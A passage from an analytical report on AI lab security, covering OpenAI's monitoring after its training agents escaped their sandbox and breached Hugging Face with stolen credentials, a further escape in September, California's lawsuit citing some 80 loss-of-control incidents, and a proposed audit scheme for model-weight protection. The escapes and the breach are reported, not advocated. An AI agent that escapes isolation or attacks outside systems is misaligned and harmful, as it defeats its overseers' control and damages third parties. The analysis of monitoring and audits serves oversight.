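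OpenAI has published some evidence that its monitoring improved. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity with its new safeguards in place. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is an easy test, because OpenAI already knew what the monitors had to catch.

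A real escape in September was a fairer test of the monitoring. A model in training reached the live internet through a configuration mistake. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The monitoring worked much faster than in July, but the isolation failed again, after OpenAI had already begun tightening it.

OpenAI has also set itself deadlines for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. It should disclose simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. More complex cases, particularly those involving other organisations, can take longer. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would fall into this group. The first six cases OpenAI published under the new process went back as far as October 2025.

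Anthropic reported fewer changes. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. METR's team inside the company could probably check both steps.

### What outsiders have confirmed

Outsiders have confirmed much of what went wrong at OpenAI but very little about the repairs. Hugging Face's own investigation matched OpenAI's on the stolen credentials. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings, but OpenAI hired it and is the public's only source for its conclusions.

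METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period begins after the missed warnings of May and June and ends before the fixes. CNA reported in October that the two groups, in their separate review of OpenAI's monitoring, said they hadn't verified the company's fixes.

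OpenAI says it worked with JFrog, the developer of the package service that the agents exploited, to reproduce the flaws and check the patches. This is the nearest thing to outside confirmation. OpenAI has since removed the service from the research environment.

### California's complaint

Several states began asking questions after the attack. Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, and Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states seeking answers. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. No court has ruled on any of his allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as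 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misleadingly told the public it tested models under strict control, with robust monitoring and secure sandboxes. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient.

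The attack alone doesn't prove this, because a company can honestly describe a control that later fails. Much will probably depend on what OpenAI knew when it made each statement, so the June alert and the employees' emails are important if the state can connect them to particular assurances.

The two sides also seem to disagree about how OpenAI found out. According to Bonta, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI says in its technical report that its own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and that it then told Hugging Face about the likely connection. Dated messages between the companies should settle this.

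Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". He called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, which makes the others sound comparable. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Without a full list, readers can't tell how many were break-ins and how many were agents briefly opening a web page they weren't supposed to see.

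Bonta says OpenAI refused to give his office detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. According to a passage quoted in Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), the company allegedly answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged "constructively" with the Attorney General's office and would keep doing so, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

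Pusateri also said the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta partly support him, but other companies' failures don't show whether OpenAI described its own safeguards accurately.

The state wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against the two named defendants, they would owe $400,000, although it could count violations in other ways. The other remedies are probably a greater threat to OpenAI. They include court-ordered changes to its practices and the surrender of any profits from misconduct.

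The allegations concern test environments and monitoring, not the theft of weights. If Bonta proves that OpenAI misdescribed those safeguards, readers would also have reason to trust its statements about weight protection less. A loss for Bonta wouldn't verify those statements. Either way, a trial could make OpenAI's internal logs and emails public.

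## What evidence would establish broad audited deployment

The California case may make some of OpenAI's records public, but only those relevant to a dispute about one company. To show that most major developers have working, audited protection for their model weights, several companies would have to produce comparable evidence for that purpose.

### A test that both sides could accept

A fair test has to satisfy a sceptic who won't take a developer's word and a developer that won't publish a map of its defences. It could have five parts:

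1. A common list of controls, worded so that an auditor can judge each one true or false. This rules out companies passing tests they wrote for themselves.
2. A full inventory of where the weights are, including copies at cloud providers and other partners. This rules out a well-guarded main store with a forgotten copy next to it.
3. Independent tests of whether the controls worked over a stated period, such as a year. This rules out a control that exists only on paper, or that someone switched on the week before the auditor arrived.
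4. A public summary of the scope and the exceptions. This rules out presenting a narrow audit as a broad one.
5. A repeat after major changes. This rules out relying on an audit of systems that the developer has since replaced.

A developer could pass an audit without publishing its network plans. Sceptics would still have to trust the auditor, but they would no longer depend on the developer's word alone.

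Some of this evidence doesn't exist yet. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues write in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that security standards for AI have multiplied while regulators and companies still lack practical ways to check who complies. The paper discloses that three of its twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells such checks, but the point is still hard to dispute.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from March 2026, is the nearest thing to a common list. It adapts a US government catalogue of security controls and includes versions of two-party authorization, software allowlisting and bandwidth limits. The draft is for the highest security level and covers only measures that take years to prepare, so it wouldn't work as a test of what companies do today, but a list for lower levels could use the same format.

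The catalogue requires two people to approve "organization-defined privileged commands", so each company decides which commands count. One developer could apply the rule to copying the weights and another only to deleting them, and both would comply. The draft helps by telling companies to concentrate on operations that involve the protected models or their encryption keys, but a common test would need every developer to use the same definition for the comparison to be fair.

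The inventory is probably the hardest part. Brundage and colleagues list the kinds of model a developer may hold besides its main product, including earlier versions, research models, previews for partners, variants for particular customers, and weights sent to a customer's own data centre. An auditor who inspects every listed location could still miss copies stored elsewhere. To look for them, the auditor could search storage for very large files, compare the list with cloud bills, and ask the staff who ran each training job where they saved the results. These checks would not find a copy that someone had taken off-site on a USB stick.

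Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company publish a summary of the audit and that the auditor confirm it is fair. The summary should also explain why the auditor left anything out, because running out of time is much less worrying than being refused access.

The audit would need repeating after major changes, but the industry has not agreed on what counts as one. For model weights, major changes could reasonably include a new cloud provider, a new storage system, a change in who may approve access, and a model dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Developers release models so often that a full audit of each one would mean auditing continuously. Instead, the auditor could recheck only what had changed and review everything else once a year.

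### Counting 42 pairs

Suppose there are seven hypothetical developers, unrelated to the five companies discussed so far, and a common list of six controls: two-party authorization, egress limits, allowlisting, change management, encryption of stored weights, and a log of every read. Pairing each developer with each control gives 7 × 6 = 42 pairs.

All seven developers state publicly that they use all six controls, which makes 42 developer-control pairs. Only one developer has had an audit, which tested all six of its controls, so audits cover 6 of the 42 pairs, or about 14%. The controls in the other 36 pairs may work well, but nobody independent has checked them.

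The figure changes if one counts sites instead of companies. Suppose the audited developer keeps weights at 20 sites and the other six developers keep them at 10 sites each. That makes 80 sites, and with six controls there are 6 × 80 = 480 combinations of a site and a control.

| What the auditor tested | Share audited, counting companies | Share audited, counting sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 20 of the developer's sites | 6 of 42, about 14% | 120 of 480, 25% |
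| Only the 4 sites the developer runs itself | 6 of 42, about 14% | 24 of 480, 5% |

Counting companies gives the same result in both rows, even though the second audit left out every cloud provider. Counting sites shows that gap and gives more weight to developers with many copies to guard, which seems right because each copy is another chance for theft.

Any single percentage can mislead. If auditors tested all six controls at four of the seven developers, they would cover 24 of the 42 developer-control pairs, or 57%, and most developers would have had a complete audit. Testing four controls at three developers and three controls at the other four would also cover 57%, but no developer would have had a complete audit. It would be better to publish the full grid of developers and controls, with the scope and date of each audit.

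### What a chip can prove

Some computer chips can produce evidence of their own through hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a report of the software it is running. It works roughly like this:

1. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. Someone who wants to check the machine sends it a fresh random number.
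3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key stored in its hardware.
4. The checker confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. The random number shows that nobody has replayed an old report.

The fingerprint can also cover a model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that fingerprints the weights once at startup, so a checker can tell exactly which model produced an answer.

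Attestation would be most useful for weights on other companies' machines. A developer could send a cloud provider encrypted weights and release the key only to chips that prove they are running approved software. Those chips would decrypt the weights inside a protected area that the provider's administrators can't read. An auditor could also collect an attestation report from every machine in the inventory instead of inspecting a sample.

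According to Gekker and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each concluded that they need this kind of protection for their most capable models. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to put it into everyday use. But a substantial gap remains between demonstrations and working systems, and there is no common standard for checking reports from different manufacturers' chips.

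The protection also has weaknesses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that attackers may learn secrets by measuring a chip's power use or timing. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker might combine several permitted operations to get data out, and that the makers of commercial AI chips don't claim their chips resist physical attacks. The last point matters for the dispute over Anthropic's cloud providers, whose staff can physically reach the machines. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that the checker must also trust the chip's manufacturer.

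A chip can attest that a server runs a program that releases the model weights only after two accounts approve. Even if that attestation is perfectly reliable, it doesn't show that two different people control the accounts, or that the second person read the request before approving it. It also doesn't reveal copies of the weights on machines that weren't checked. An auditor would still have to interview staff, read the logs and look for stray copies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) takes a similar view, that attestation works best alongside institutional checks.

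### Objections to audited disclosure

Developers may worry that publishing audit results helps attackers, which is a good reason to delay or redact some findings but not to withhold them all. A full report could help attackers, so Brundage and colleagues would give it only to the board, senior executives and in some cases regulators, and give the public a summary. Exceptions are the most sensitive part, because disclosing an unfixed one shows a thief where to try. A company could publish only the number of open exceptions and describe each one after fixing it.

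Auditors given access to model weights could also leak them. Mistral's and Meta's models leaked after the companies began sharing them with business partners and researchers, and an auditor with a copy of the weights would pose the same risk. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish cite these leaks as a reason for concern. They suggest that auditors work in secure rooms, where they must hand over their phones and can't remove paper or drives, or on laptops that have a screen and keyboard but no way to copy files. They haven't worked out what this would cost.

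Most of this test requires only access records, not the weights. Those records are sensitive too, but an auditor may be able to check them without the developer handing them over. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how several parties could use secure hardware to share encrypted data that only one agreed program can read. A developer and an auditor could agree on a program that counts how often someone opened the weights without approval. The auditor would see only the count and a signature confirming that the agreed program produced it.

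Another objection to common lists is that they reward box-ticking. If auditors check only whether a second person approved each request, a company can comply by having someone approve every request without reviewing it. Brundage and colleagues share this concern and recommend fixed goals with methods that can change. The goal might be that no one acting alone can get a usable copy of the weights, and the auditor could try any agreed method of getting one. This makes box-ticking harder, but it also makes results from different auditors harder to compare and lets companies choose a lenient auditor. A short list of fixed tests, plus some freedom for auditors to investigate, is probably the best compromise.

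Companies with different systems may also need different controls. For example, if employees can reach sensitive systems only through locked-down terminals, an allowlist on their ordinary laptops adds less protection. The test can let a developer substitute another control that achieves the same goal. The EU's Code of Practice already permits substitutes. In this test, the auditor would decide whether the substitute is good enough, and the summary would list it. If a control didn't apply at all to one of the seven hypothetical developers, the total would drop to 41 pairs.

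An auditor who samples records can find out whether staff followed a rule, but not whether a foreign intelligence service could get around it. Even Thiergart and colleagues, who are writing a standard for defending against such attackers, say they don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, or whether encryption can protect long-distance links between sites.

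A developer that claims its safeguards can withstand attacks by states would therefore need other evidence, such as simulated attacks by teams with comparable skills. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for such tests second among their most cost-effective priorities. But the claim of broad audited deployment doesn't require safeguards that can withstand states. If each summary lists the attackers that the controls are meant to stop, readers shouldn't confuse the two claims.

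### What self-interest and shared practice suggest

Even without audits, there is a decent argument that most major developers protect their weights. A company that spends billions on a model has good reason to stop rivals from copying it. Customers such as banks and government agencies increasingly want proof of strong security before they share sensitive data. Many basic protections, such as encryption and multi-factor login, are also standard products that a company can buy.

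Good practice also spreads between developers. The acknowledgements in the draft SL5 standard include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. Another contributor moved from Google to Anthropic. These people know what their peers consider normal, and some of that knowledge has probably reached their own systems. The list was unfinished and includes nobody from Meta or SpaceXAI, so this evidence is weaker for those two. RAND's guess that most frontier developers might already follow the lower-level measures for protecting research know-how supports the same conclusion.

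This evidence makes it very likely that at least three of the five major developers encrypt their stored weights, require multi-factor login and keep some record of access. It is less convincing evidence that they use controls that slow researchers down, such as requiring a second approval for every access.

Self-interest alone leads a company to spend too little on security because the company doesn't bear all the harm from a theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a control costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 2% to 1%. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, the control saves it an average of $20 million a year, which is less than the control costs. If the theft would also do $10 billion of harm to everyone else, the control prevents an average of $120 million of total harm a year, more than twice its cost. Gekker and colleagues call for public investment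 partly because companies can't justify some security measures commercially.

The most demanding measures also disrupt daily work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that protecting research know-how at the top two levels could mean isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and that companies might need government help with some of these measures. They expect protecting weights to interfere less with productivity, since a company can keep them in fewer places. Even so, a developer racing its competitors has good reason to delay such measures.

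A safeguard can fail even when its developer wants it to work. OpenAI had strong reasons to keep its agents out of Hugging Face, but they still got in. A company that cares a great deal about protecting its model weights can still overlook a copy in a research folder.

Outsiders also can't tell developers apart by their self-interest. Brundage and colleagues point out that a less cautious company can make much the same claims as a careful one while spending less on safety. Anyone who judges the two companies by the incentives they share would give them equal credit. The careful company would benefit from an audit that the other couldn't pass.
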